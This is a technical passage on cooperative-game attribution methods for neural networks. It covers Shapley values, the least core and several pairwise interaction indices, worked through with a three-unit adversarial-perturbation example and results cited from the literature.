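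The equal split is reasonable for measuring the effect of each input's presence, since setting either input to zero removes the whole output, but it doesn't predict the effect of further changes. In another of their examples, a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The average score is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x for that person is 2. Yet 2 is the highest possible score, so increasing x further would lower it. Likewise, a high Shapley value for a perturbed region doesn't mean that a stronger perturbation there would raise the margin further.

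People also tend to prefer some contrasts when they explain an event. Kumar and colleagues describe a species of beetle that grows long wings if it has either of two mutations and lives at a certain temperature. People would rather explain the wings by the temperature, which is necessary, than by either mutation. Kumar and colleagues see this as incompatible with dividing the credit among all three causes. However, if a combination of causes is worth 1 when it produces long wings and 0 otherwise, the temperature gets a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The temperature gets the most credit, which matches people's preference, but the mutations that people might leave out also get some.

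Other critics define importance logically. They call a feature relevant if its value belongs to some set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any value were dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples where a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are boolean functions (functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1) in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones.

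The three-unit game has a milder mismatch. A and B together fool the network whether or not C is on, and C is in no minimal set that guarantees a wrong answer. C is therefore irrelevant to the wrong answer, but it gets 5/3 points out of 6. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that such problems arise partly because the Shapley value counts coalitions that it should not.

The choice of worth explains this case more simply, because C does move the margin. If a coalition is instead worth 1 when it fools the network and 0 when it doesn't, A and B get ½ each and C gets nothing. When adding more perturbed units can never make a wrong answer right again, this binary game gives zero to the irrelevant units and no others. That condition isn't guaranteed in real networks, and the binary game also discards how close each coalition came to changing the answer.

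Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

### Fairness and explanation

The Shapley value's properties were meant to describe a reasonable division of a payoff. Serrano presents the value as a normative answer, based on the principle that those who contribute more to their groups should be paid more. This fairness argument does not apply to pixels, so anyone who uses the same properties for explanation needs a separate reason for each property.

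Linearity has drawn the most criticism. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums) "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. Without additivity, other rules are possible, such as giving zero to units that never add anything and dividing the total equally among the rest. In the three-unit game, this rule would give each unit 2 and ignore almost everything in the table of margins.

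Young proves, without assuming linearity or the dummy property, that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if a unit adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another with the same players, its score in the first game must be at least as high. Suppose we apply the same perturbation to two networks, and region A raises the margin more on the second network in every coalition. A measure that gave A a lower score on the second network would be hard to defend. Young's proof needs only the weaker condition that a unit's score depends solely on its own marginal contributions.

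Linearity is also useful in perturbation games because it makes a unit's score for a difference of logits equal to the difference of its scores for each logit. Efficiency is harder to justify, because dividing up a total effect requires it but importance in the everyday sense need not add up to anything. For example, if an attack needs two changes to succeed, both could be called fully important.

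These disagreements matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which explanation is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers.

### The least core

The core, an older idea in cooperative game theory, sets a condition on every coalition instead of averaging. With effects measured relative to v(∅), all the scores must add up to the total effect, and the scores of each coalition's members must add up to at least the effect of that coalition on its own. In economics, a group that received less could do better by leaving.

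Sometimes no scores meet this condition. In Serrano's example, any two of three voters can win a prize of 1. Each pair's scores would have to sum to at least 1, so all three scores would have to sum to at least 1.5, which is more than the prize. The three-unit game has the same problem. A and B achieve 5 together and C achieves 2 alone, so the scores would have to sum to at least 7, but the total is only 6.

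The least core lowers the requirement for every coalition by the same amount, ε, and uses the smallest ε that makes a solution possible. Here ε is ½, C gets 1.5, and A and B share 4.5. A can get anything from 1 to 3.5, and B gets the rest. Picking one split requires a further rule, such as minimizing the sum of squared scores, which gives A and B 2.25 each.

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, propose the least core as a complement to the Shapley value in image classification. They study what they call contextual distractors, regions that lower a class's logit when added to the rest of the image. Such a region may raise the logit when little else is visible, so its Shapley value, which is an average of its contributions, can be positive. The least core limits this credit, because a region's score can be at most ε above the change in the logit when that region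 is added last.

In a photograph of a stove, the distractor is the fire. Adding the fire to a partly masked image that already showed strong evidence of a stove lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was still 3.60, compared with 0.85 under the least core.

They compared the two methods on natural images with two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The controls were random regions that also affected the prediction but didn't switch from helping to harming. The average scores were:

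| Network and regions | Shapley value | Least core | Regions where Shapley is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, random regions | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16, distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, random regions | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

Nagarajan and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog and 30% of the cats. For each network, they then selected 100 cat photographs in which the marker raised the cat logit when there was little other evidence of a cat and lowered it when there was a lot. For ResNet-50, the average score of a marker patch was 0.220 with the Shapley value, 0.076 with the Banzhaf value and 0.041 with the least core. For ViT-B/16, the scores were 0.419, 0.355 and −0.221.

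These results show that the methods differ substantially on such regions, but not that the least core explains the predictions better. Nagarajan and colleagues chose the distractors because they helped in weak contexts and harmed in strong ones, the pattern their theory links to a gap between the methods. Whether a region like the fire deserves a low score depends on whether its effect in the complete image should count for more than its effect elsewhere. The games also use masked photographs, so they don't show how often adversarial perturbations contain regions that help an attack at first and hinder it later.

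Computing the least core exactly requires a constraint for every coalition, so Nagarajan and colleagues sampled coalitions by including each patch with probability one half. The guaranteed limit on a distractor's score comes from the constraint for the coalition of every patch except the distractor. Random sampling would almost never select that coalition from a grid of 49 or 64 patches, so the limit may not hold for the scores they report.

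## The interaction between two perturbed units

In the three-unit game, changing region A raises the margin by 1 when the rest of the photograph is intact and by 4 when B has already changed. The Shapley value includes both numbers in A's average contribution. The difference between the two measures how much A and B depend on each other.

### Comparing a pair with its members

The simplest test for interaction compares v({i, j}) with v({i}) + v({j}), but it works only when the empty coalition has a value of zero. Here the original photograph has a margin of −4. A and B each raise it by 1, to −3, and together they raise it by 5, to +1, so the surplus is 5 − 2 = 3. The simple test gives 1 − (−6) = 7, which is 4 too high because the sum of the two separate margins counts the starting margin twice.

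Even after this correction, the test covers only the case where nothing else has changed. If C is already on, A and B together raise the margin from −2 to +2, and each alone raises it by 1, so the surplus is 2. A and C show no surplus on the original photograph, but once B is on, their joint effect is one point less than the sum of their separate effects. An experimenter who tested A and C only on the original photograph would wrongly conclude that they act independently.

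The sign of the surplus from two changes can also reverse depending on whether a third change is on. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) discusses a majority vote among three people. An attack would have the same structure if it needed at least two of three changes, in any combination, to fool the network. Let a coalition of changes be worth 1 if it fools the network and 0 otherwise. When the third change is off, the other two succeed only together, so their surplus is +1. When the third is on, either of the other two is enough, so their surplus is −1.

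A full test therefore repeats the comparison in every context S, meaning every set of other units that might already be on. The result in one context is the mixed difference:

Δ_ij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

Grouping the terms differently gives

Δ_ij(S) = [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

which is what i adds when j is on, minus what i adds when j is off. Swapping i and j leaves the result unchanged, so B affects A's contribution by exactly as much as A affects B's.

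### The index

The pairwise interaction, or Shapley interaction index, is a weighted average of the mixed differences:

I_ij = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i,j}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δ_ij(S).

The weights add up to one. A context can contain from 0 to n − 2 other units, and each of these n − 1 sizes gets the same total weight, split equally among the contexts of that size. With four units, the empty context gets 1/3, the two contexts with one other unit get 1/6 each, and the context with both other units gets 1/3.

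With three units there are only two contexts for each pair, and each gets half the weight:

| Pair | Mixed difference, third unit off | Mixed difference, third unit on | I_ij |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A and C | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| B and C | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The interaction has the same units as the worth, so A and B add an average of 2.5 margin points by acting together. A value near zero can mean that two units never affect each other, or that positive and negative mixed differences cancel. In the majority game, I_ij is zero for every pair because +1 and −1 get equal weight. Averaging separately for each context size can reveal the cancellation.

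### Three ways to read the same number

Wang and colleagues describe the interaction between two perturbation units as the change in one unit's importance when the other is present. Their formula instead compares the importance of the pair, treated as one unit, with that of its two members. They prove that both descriptions give the weighted average above.

The proof relies on the fact that, in a game with n − 1 players, the Shapley weight for joining a coalition S is |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, which is also the weight in I_ij. Below, p(S) denotes this weight, and every sum runs over the sets S that contain neither i nor j.

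Suppose first that j is always on. The other n − 1 units play a game among themselves, and the Shapley value of i in that game is

Σ p(S) [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})].

If j is always off, the Shapley value of i is

Σ p(S) [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves the mixed difference inside the brackets, so the result is I_ij. In the example, A adds 4 or 3, depending on C, when B is always on, which averages 3.5. It adds 1 in both cases when B is always off, so the change in A's importance is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5.

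Now fuse i and j into a single player that switches both on together. This game also has n − 1 players, and the fused player's Shapley value is

Σ p(S) [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S)].

From this, subtract the Shapley value of i with j always off and that of j with i always off. The bracket becomes

[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S)] − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] − [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

which simplifies to Δ_ij(S). The fused pair AB adds 5 without C and 4 with it, so its value is 4.5. A and B are worth 1 each when the other is absent, and 4.5 − 1 − 1 = 2.5.

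The values of A and B in this calculation must come from games in which the other unit is always off. Subtracting their ordinary Shapley values, 13/6 each, would leave only 1/6. With just two units, the result would be zero however strongly they interacted, because their ordinary Shapley values add up to the total effect of the pair.

### From Owen to the axioms

In *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (1972), Owen extended coalition games to cases where each player joins with some probability. According to Marichal and Mathonet, Owen also averaged the mixed difference of two players over the coalitions of the others and called the result their "co-value". About twenty years later, Murofushi and Soneda independently arrived at the same index while studying decisions based on several criteria. Their players were the criteria, such as a car's price and comfort, and they interpreted the index as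 a measure of interaction. Michel Grabisch then extended it from pairs to sets of any size.

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, gave the index an axiomatic basis. Fujimoto and colleagues restate the result as a series of steps, each of which narrows the choice of index:

1. Linearity requires the interaction in a sum of two games to be the sum of the interactions in each. It implies that an index must be a weighted sum of the worths of coalitions.
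2. The dummy axiom requires a unit that adds the same amount to every coalition to have no interaction with any other unit. Together with linearity, it implies that the index is a weighted sum of mixed differences.
3. Symmetry requires the index not to depend on the units' labels. The weights can then depend only on the sizes of the sets.
4. The recursive axiom requires the interaction of i and j to equal the value of i with j always present minus its value with j always absent. Adding efficiency for single units leaves only the Shapley interaction index.

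The recursive axiom turns the change-in-importance reading into a requirement. Together with the Shapley value for single units, it determines I_ij, which is the difference between two Shapley values. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry are then needed only to determine the values of single units. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, find the recursive axiom less natural than Shapley's original ones for much the same reason. The axiom guarantees uniqueness by specifying how to calculate interactions from the values of single units.

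Fujimoto and colleagues replace the recursive axiom with a condition on partnerships. Two units form a partnership if neither affects any coalition until both are on. Such a pair behaves like a single unit, so the condition requires its interaction to equal the value of the fused player. This condition is easier to defend than the recursive axiom because it concerns only an extreme case where the right answer seems fairly clear. Fujimoto and colleagues also add monotonicity axioms, which imply that the weights are never negative. For pairs, these axioms require that no interaction be negative if no mixed difference in the game is negative. The Shapley interaction index is again the only index that satisfies these axioms and Shapley's efficiency axiom.

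However, efficiency here still requires only that the Shapley values of single units add up to the total effect, and places no condition on the sum of the interactions.

### Dividends

The dividends d(T), the parts of the worth that each need every unit in T, determine the interaction as well as the Shapley value. The worth of any coalition is the sum of the dividends of all the sets inside it, including the empty set, whose dividend is v(∅). Conversely,

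d(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T|−|S|) v(S).

In the three-unit game, d(AB) is 3, d(ABC) is −1 and the other two pairs have dividends of zero.

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, show how to obtain the mixed difference from the dividends:

Δ_ij(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} d(L ∪ {i, j}).

This follows from writing each of the four worths in the mixed difference as a sum of dividends. Dividends that don't require both i and j cancel, which leaves those that require both, with or without units from the context. The mixed difference of A and B is therefore d(AB) = 3 without C and d(AB) + d(ABC) = 2 with C.

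Averaging over contexts gives short formulas for both Shapley measures:

φ_i = Σ_{T containing i} d(T) / |T|

I_ij = Σ_{T containing i and j} d(T) / (|T| − 1).

The denominators come from switching on the units in a random order. The dividend of a set T is added when the last unit of T switches on. Each of the |T| units is equally likely to be last, so each gets an equal share, 1/|T|. For the interaction I_ij, units i and j are fused into one, which leaves T with |T| − 1 units. The dividend counts towards I_ij when the fused pair comes last, which has probability 1/(|T| − 1).

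For A and B, this gives 3/1 + (−1)/2 = 2.5. For A and C, it gives 0 − 1/2 = −0.5. The pair A and C has a dividend of zero, so its negative interaction comes entirely from the dividend of the set of three.

A pairwise interaction can be nonzero even if no effect in the network belongs to that pair alone. Suppose an attack raises the margin by 1 only when all ten of its units are on. Every pair then has a dividend of zero but an interaction of 1/9. The interaction is positive because turning on one unit increases the average effect of turning on the other, even though turning on only two units has no effect.

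### Why interactions do not add up to the output

In the example, the full perturbation raises the margin by 6 points, and the Shapley values already add up to 6. The three interactions add up to 1.5, so adding them to the Shapley values gives 7.5 instead of 6.

The dividends explain the extra amount. A set T of t units contains t(t − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair receives d(T)/(t − 1), so the pairs together receive t/2 times the dividend. The sum over all pairs therefore includes the dividend of a pair once, that of a set of three one and a half times, and that of a set of ten five times. It excludes the dividends of single units. Here the sum is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1.5 = 1.5.

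If a set T of t units contains unit i, then t − 1 of its pairs include i, and together they receive d(T). The sum of a unit's interactions with all the others is therefore the sum of the dividends of every set of two or more units that contains it. This equals what the unit adds when it comes last minus what it adds when it comes first. A adds 3 when it comes last and 1 when it comes first, and its interactions add up to 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. C adds 1 when it comes last and 2 when it comes first, and its interactions add up to −1. A unit's interactions thus measure how the rest of the perturbation changes its effect, not its share of the total.

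Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, consider the failure to add up a serious defect. Their example is a model with three features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c x₁x₂x₃.

For a model that adds three binary features and c times their product, Dhamdhere and colleagues would expect a main effect of 1 for each feature and an interaction of c/3 for each pair. The Shapley interaction index instead gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. When the output is the product of n features, the pairs' interactions add up to n/2 times the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this inflation and note that no single correction factor would remove it, because the right factor depends on how many features the model combines.

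This is a defect if someone uses the index to divide the perturbation's effect into shares, for example by claiming that 2.5 of the 6 margin points belong to A and B as a pair. I_ij is defined as the average change that one unit makes to another's contribution, which gives no reason to expect the averages for different pairs to sum to the output.

### Other pairwise measures

Several other measures account for the whole output with one term for each unit and one for each pair. SHAP interaction values do this while keeping I_ij. They give half of each interaction to each member of the pair and subtract those halves from the members' Shapley values. The remainder is the unit's main effect:

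main effect of i = φ_i − ½ Σ_{j ≠ i} I_ij.

A's main effect is 13/6 − ½ × 2 = 7/6, and C's is 5/3 + ½ = 13/6. The main effects add up to 4.5 and the interactions to 1.5, for a total of 6. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) describes a generalization called n-Shapley values, which can also include terms for larger sets.

A main effect obtained by subtraction can be negative even if the feature raises the output on its own. In the model F above, each feature alone raises the output by 1 and has a Shapley value of 1 + c/3. Subtracting half of each of its two interactions, which are both c/2, leaves a main effect of 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is greater than 6. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this, but their numbers are slightly wrong. They give the main effect as 1 − c/3, which would be negative when c is greater than 3, but those main effects and the interactions would add up to 3 + c/2 instead of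 the model's output of 3 + c.

Dhamdhere and colleagues define the Shapley–Taylor index by dropping the recursive axiom and requiring the single and pair terms together to add up to the total effect. They also add the interaction distribution axiom, which keeps any effect that needs several units out of the single terms when the explanation stops at pairs. Each single term is then the effect of switching that unit on while all the others are off. Each pair term is an average of mixed differences over random orders, where the context contains the units that come before both members of the pair. Small contexts get more weight, because few units tend to come before both i and j. In the three-unit game, the pair A and B gets 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 ≈ 2.67.

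Dhamdhere and colleagues used this index on a network that scores the sentiment of film reviews. In a review that said fans "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation amounted to 0.778 of the total change in the score. In a model of house prices, most of the influential pairs of features were substitutes, meaning that their interactions had the opposite sign to their main effects. They suspect this was because the features were correlated.

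The majority example, in which a motion passes if at least two of three voters support it, is intended to favour the Shapley–Taylor index. That index gives each pair of voters 1/3, whereas I_ij is zero for every pair, although no voter can pass a motion alone. Both measures average the same two mixed differences, which are +1 when the third voter is absent and −1 when the third voter is present. I_ij weights them equally, so they cancel, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives the +1 twice as much weight.

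This uneven weighting makes the result depend on which state of a unit counts as present. Suppose the players in the majority attack are the original regions instead of the perturbed ones. The network is then fooled if at most one original region remains. Each mixed difference still uses the same four worths, but the contexts swap places because the third region is now present when its change is off. The Shapley–Taylor value of each pair becomes −1/3, while I_ij stays at zero. For any pair, swapping which state counts as present turns the Shapley–Taylor index into the chaining interaction index, which Marichal and Roubens derived for other reasons in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*. Using the Shapley–Taylor index therefore requires justifying a starting point. For an adversarial perturbation, the original photograph is a natural choice.

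Faith-Shap, by Tsai and colleagues, approximates the worths of all 2^n coalitions using one term for each unit and each pair, since these terms usually can't reproduce every worth exactly. It chooses the terms that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors over the coalitions, while matching the worths of the empty and full coalitions exactly. With only the single-unit terms, the same procedure gives the Shapley value. With the pair terms included, Faith-Shap satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency, and Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index obtained from such a fit satisfies all four.

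Those four axioms do not determine a unique index, because SHAP interaction values and the Shapley–Taylor index also satisfy them. In the three-unit game, Faith-Shap happens to give the same values as SHAP interaction values. The Faith-Shap terms reproduce the margins of the original and fully perturbed photographs and are off by 0.17 on each of the other six. The Shapley–Taylor terms reproduce every margin except those with two units on, where they are off by 0.33.

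The **Banzhaf interaction index** gives every context the same weight. It satisfies the recursive axiom, but it builds on the Banzhaf values of single units, which needn't add up to the total effect. Instead of efficiency, the index satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that a fused pair's value equals the sum of its members' values. A and B each have a Banzhaf value of 2.25, and the fused pair has 4.5. According to Marichal and Mathonet, the Banzhaf interactions are also the pair terms in the best-fitting approximation when every coalition counts equally and no worth has to be matched exactly. In the three-unit game, that fit misses each of the eight margins by 0.125.

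The full results for the three-unit game are:

| Measure | A and B (each) | C | A with B | A with C, B with C (each) | Sum of all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and I_ij | 2.17 | 1.67 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 7.50 |
| Banzhaf values and interactions | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 7.75 |
| SHAP interaction values, halves combined | 1.17 | 2.17 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 6.00 |
| Faith-Shap | 1.17 | 2.17 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 6.00 |
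| Shapley–Taylor | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.67 | −0.33 | 6.00 |

With only three units, most of the pair terms agree, because any measure that gives the two contexts equal weight must produce 2.5. They separate as the number of units grows. Owen's extension provides a convenient way to compare them. Switch on each of the other units independently with probability x and take the expected mixed difference of i and j. All four indices average this quantity over x, but with different weights:

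| Pair term | Weight on x | Pair's share of a dividend of t units | Share when t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_ij | Equal from 0 to 1 | 1/(t − 1) | 0.333 |
| Faith-Shap | 6x(1 − x) | 6/(t(t + 1)) | 0.300 |
| Banzhaf interaction | All at x = ½ | 1/2^(t−2) | 0.250 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2(1 − x) | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 0.167 |

The weights can even change the sign. Tsai and colleagues consider a task for 11 people. Nobody achieves anything alone. A group of two or more produces one unit of output per person, minus p for each pair of people in it, since any two may fail to cooperate. The mixed difference is 2 − p when nobody else is present, −1 − p with one other person and −p in every larger group. The pair terms are:

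| Pair term | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| I_ij | 0 | −0.100 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.100 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.091 | −0.191 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −0.114 | −0.214 |

Tsai and colleagues argue that the answer should be close to −p, which favours Faith-Shap. That is reasonable if large groups are typical, since the mixed difference is −p in all but 10 of the 512 contexts. I_ij gives those 10 contexts a fifth of the total weight because they cover two of the ten possible sizes. Someone interested in how a team gets started would have reason to give them that much weight.

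The choice of measure therefore depends on the question. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) likewise treats the two kinds of efficiency as suited to different contexts. I_ij is appropriate for measuring how much one change affects another's contribution, averaged equally over context sizes. To divide the full change in the margin among units and pairs, an experimenter needs a measure whose terms add up to that change, and should name the measure used, because different ones can divide the same change differently.

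One ambiguity remains whichever of these four indices is used. It arises even with two units, where there is only one context and all four agree. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that two features that can replace each other may have the same interaction as two where one disables the other. Suppose the value is 1 if the network is fooled and 0 otherwise. If either of two changes is enough to fool the network, the value is 1 for each change alone and 1 for both together, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In another attack, the first change fools the network only against a dark background, and the second change lightens the background. The value is 1 for the first change alone, 0 for the second alone and 0 for both together, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1 again.

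Oh's remedy is to report a feature's effect alone, its effect in context and the effect of the remaining features without it. In his tests, interaction values alone never distinguished the two cases, while labels based on these three quantities identified them with accuracies of 0.74 to 0.76.

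## What a non-zero interaction shows about the model

In the three-unit game, regions A and B have an interaction of 2.5 margin points. That number comes from eight runs of a network on eight versions of one photograph, but researchers usually want to learn something about the network itself. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) makes the strong claim that an explanation built from a related interaction measure, which assigns effects to sets of inputs, "precisely shows the detailed inference logic" of a network. It says attribution methods only score the importance of each input.

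To get from a measured I_ij to the claim that a model relies on features in combination, an analyst needs four premises:

1. The worth v(S) reports the model's behaviour.
2. A non-zero I_ij means that the effects of units i and j do not add.
3. Effects that do not add mean that the model uses the two features in combination.
4. What holds for this perturbation holds for the features of the input.

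Premise 2 is close to a theorem, but premises 3 and 4 can fail in quite ordinary cases.

### Behaviour on mixed inputs

A worth comes from running the network, so it is always an accurate record of what the network did with that input. However, the network's behaviour on mixed inputs may not be a reliable guide to its behaviour on the inputs it receives in use.

Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on explanation methods that exploits this gap. A developer can train a model that discriminates against real applicants but shows no bias on the mixed inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. The explanation then looks fair, even though every worth used to compute it is correct.

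With adversarial perturbations, the mixed images are themselves possible attacks, so premise 1 holds for a conclusion about how the network handles those images. It is less secure for a conclusion about the full attack. With 256 regions, the index gives less than 1% of its total weight to the two contexts in which none or all of the other regions are perturbed. An analyst who cares about the original and fully perturbed photographs should report the mixed differences in those two contexts separately.

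### What the average hides

If the effects of two units add in every context, every mixed difference is zero, and so is the index I_ij. An exact, non-zero I_ij therefore means that their effects don't add in at least one context. An estimate from sampled contexts needs a margin of error to support this conclusion.

A non-zero index doesn't show which contexts the interaction comes from. In the earlier attack that needs all ten of its units, for example, each pair's positive interaction comes entirely from the context where the other eight are on.

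An index of zero can also hide mixed differences that cancel, as in the majority attack. Suppose three regions each raise the margin by 1 alone, the pair A and B has a dividend of 1, and the set of all three has a dividend of −2:

| Units on | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | −4 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Without C, changing A and B together raises the margin by 3, one more than the sum of their separate effects. With C on, it raises the margin by only 1, one less than the sum. The mixed differences are +1 and −1, and I_AB is zero.

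Averaging separately for each context size would expose this case, but not every case. Suppose there is a fourth region, D, and the mixed difference of A and B is +1 when only C is on, −1 when only D is on, and zero when neither or both are on. The average is then zero for every context size. The average of the absolute mixed differences, with the same weights, is 1/3, which reveals the interaction. Oh reports a mean absolute interaction for the same reason.

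Interactions can also cancel when an analyst averages over inputs. Oh trained a model to predict medical insurance charges and measured how the other features changed the effect of smoking. On average, the other features raised that effect by $7,198 among smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more and lowered it by $8,804 among smokers with a lower index. An average over all smokers would be small and misleading because these changes would largely cancel. The higher-index group had only seven people, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

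### Interactions created by the output scale

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend, because effects can fail to add for reasons that have nothing to do with how a network combines features. Consider a network with two classes and a photograph with a margin of −4. Two units each raise the margin by 3, whether or not the other is on, so their effects on the margin add exactly. The same four runs look different on other scales:

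| Units on | Logit margin | Wrong-class probability | Log of that probability | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| First only | −1 | 0.269 | −1.31 | 0.31 |
| Second only | −1 | 0.269 | −1.31 | 0.31 |
| Both | +2 | 0.881 | −0.13 | 2.13 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **+0.36** | **−1.52** | **+1.52** |

Two analysts could both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the two changes reinforce or duplicate each other, depending on how they define the worth. If the worth is 1 when the network is fooled and 0 otherwise, the interaction is +1, as if both changes were logically necessary to fool the network.

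The cause is the curvature of the function that turns the margin into the reported number. Call that function g, let m be the starting margin, and let the units raise the margin by a and b. The mixed difference is then

g(m + a + b) − g(m + a) − g(m + b) + g(m) = ∫₀ᵃ ∫₀ᵇ g″(m + s + t) dt ds.

When a and b are both positive, any function that curves upwards, like the loss, gives a positive interaction. The log-probability curves downwards, so its interaction is always negative. The probability curves upwards below a margin of zero and downwards above it, so its interaction can have either sign. Suppose a third unit raises the margin by 5, again regardless of the others. When it is on, the first two units start from a margin of +1, and their interaction on the probability scale changes from +0.36 to −0.23. The sign changes even though each unit's effect on the margin is independent of the others.

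Statisticians have long known about this problem. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, stress that a statistical interaction doesn't imply that two causes work together biologically. They call an interaction removable if transforming the outcome makes the effects add. In one of their examples, a study of lung cancer, the relative risk was 21.7 for smokers, 10.2 for people with high asbestos exposure, and 43.1 for people with both, compared with non-smokers not exposed to asbestos. The interaction is +12.2 for relative risk but −1.64 for its logarithm. The first was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the data were compatible with additive effects on relative risk but showed a negative interaction on the log scale.

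Berrington de González and Cox see no general way to decide which scale reflects the biology, so they choose a scale to suit the purpose. The investigators wanted to know whether to make a special effort to help people with asbestos exposure stop smoking. That depends on how many cases quitting would prevent, so the relevant scale is the risk itself. Additive risks meant that no special programme was necessary.

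### Choosing a scale for a classifier

The last steps of a neural network's calculation, the softmax and the loss, are known and contain no learned parameters. If an interaction appears on the probability but not on the logits, the softmax created it, and it isn't evidence of anything the network learned about the class. This is a good reason to measure interactions on logits when studying how the network works. The probability may still be the better choice for studying how two changes affect the risk of a wrong automatic decision.

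An interaction in a single logit may have no effect on the model's predictions. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses the logit of a single class as the output. If two changes together raised every logit by 5 more than the sum of their separate effects, each logit would show an interaction of +5, but the interaction would not affect any prediction. Using the difference between two logits as the output avoids this problem.

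The logit margin has a different weakness, because the highest-scoring wrong class can vary. Suppose the cat logit stays at 4 while the dog and truck logits start at 0. One change raises the dog logit by 2 and the other raises the truck logit by 2. The margin is −4 at first, −2 after either change and still −2 after both, which gives an interaction of −2. Every logit is additive here, and the interaction comes from taking the maximum over the wrong classes. If the analyst uses the same wrong class throughout, for example by measuring the dog logit minus the cat logit, the interaction is zero.

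Some evidence suggests that effects on the logit scale are often roughly additive. The difference between two logits equals the log-odds between their classes. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found that summing the separate effects of small wording changes on the log-odds explained about 75% of the variation in language models' answers in the median case.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared scales in a setting where the right answer was known. The models were language-model classifiers that read notes about patients. The notes described routine cases, but the instructions told the models to classify a note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules required any one of the words and others required both. Delaunay kept only the cases where the model obeyed the rule,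 treated words as units, and computed the Shapley interaction index among the most important ones. A rule counted as recovered if the index singled out the planted words and gave their interactions the right sign, negative for "or" and positive for "and":

| Planted rule | Recovered using probability | Recovered using log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 57.1% | 89.3% |
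| Both of two words | 100% | 92.0% |

Delaunay attributes the poor results on probability to saturation. When a note contains two signs of an emergency, removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so a large loss of evidence is hard to see in the probability. The log-odds do slightly worse on the "both" rule because they magnify small fluctuations in probabilities close to zero.

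These results are the best support here for premise 3, because the models followed the planted combinations and the index usually found them. But every text in the comparison had a planted combination, so the experiment measures how often the index detects a real rule, not how often a strong interaction appears when there is no rule.

### Interactions that survive a change of scale

A more general way to address the scale problem is to look for interactions that no increasing transformation can remove. Berrington de González and Cox give an example from a study of hormone replacement therapy. Among women with a body mass index below 25, users of one type of therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of women who had never used it. Among women with an index of 30 or more, users had 0.67 times the risk. An increasing transformation can change the size of these differences but not their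 direction, so it can't remove the interaction.

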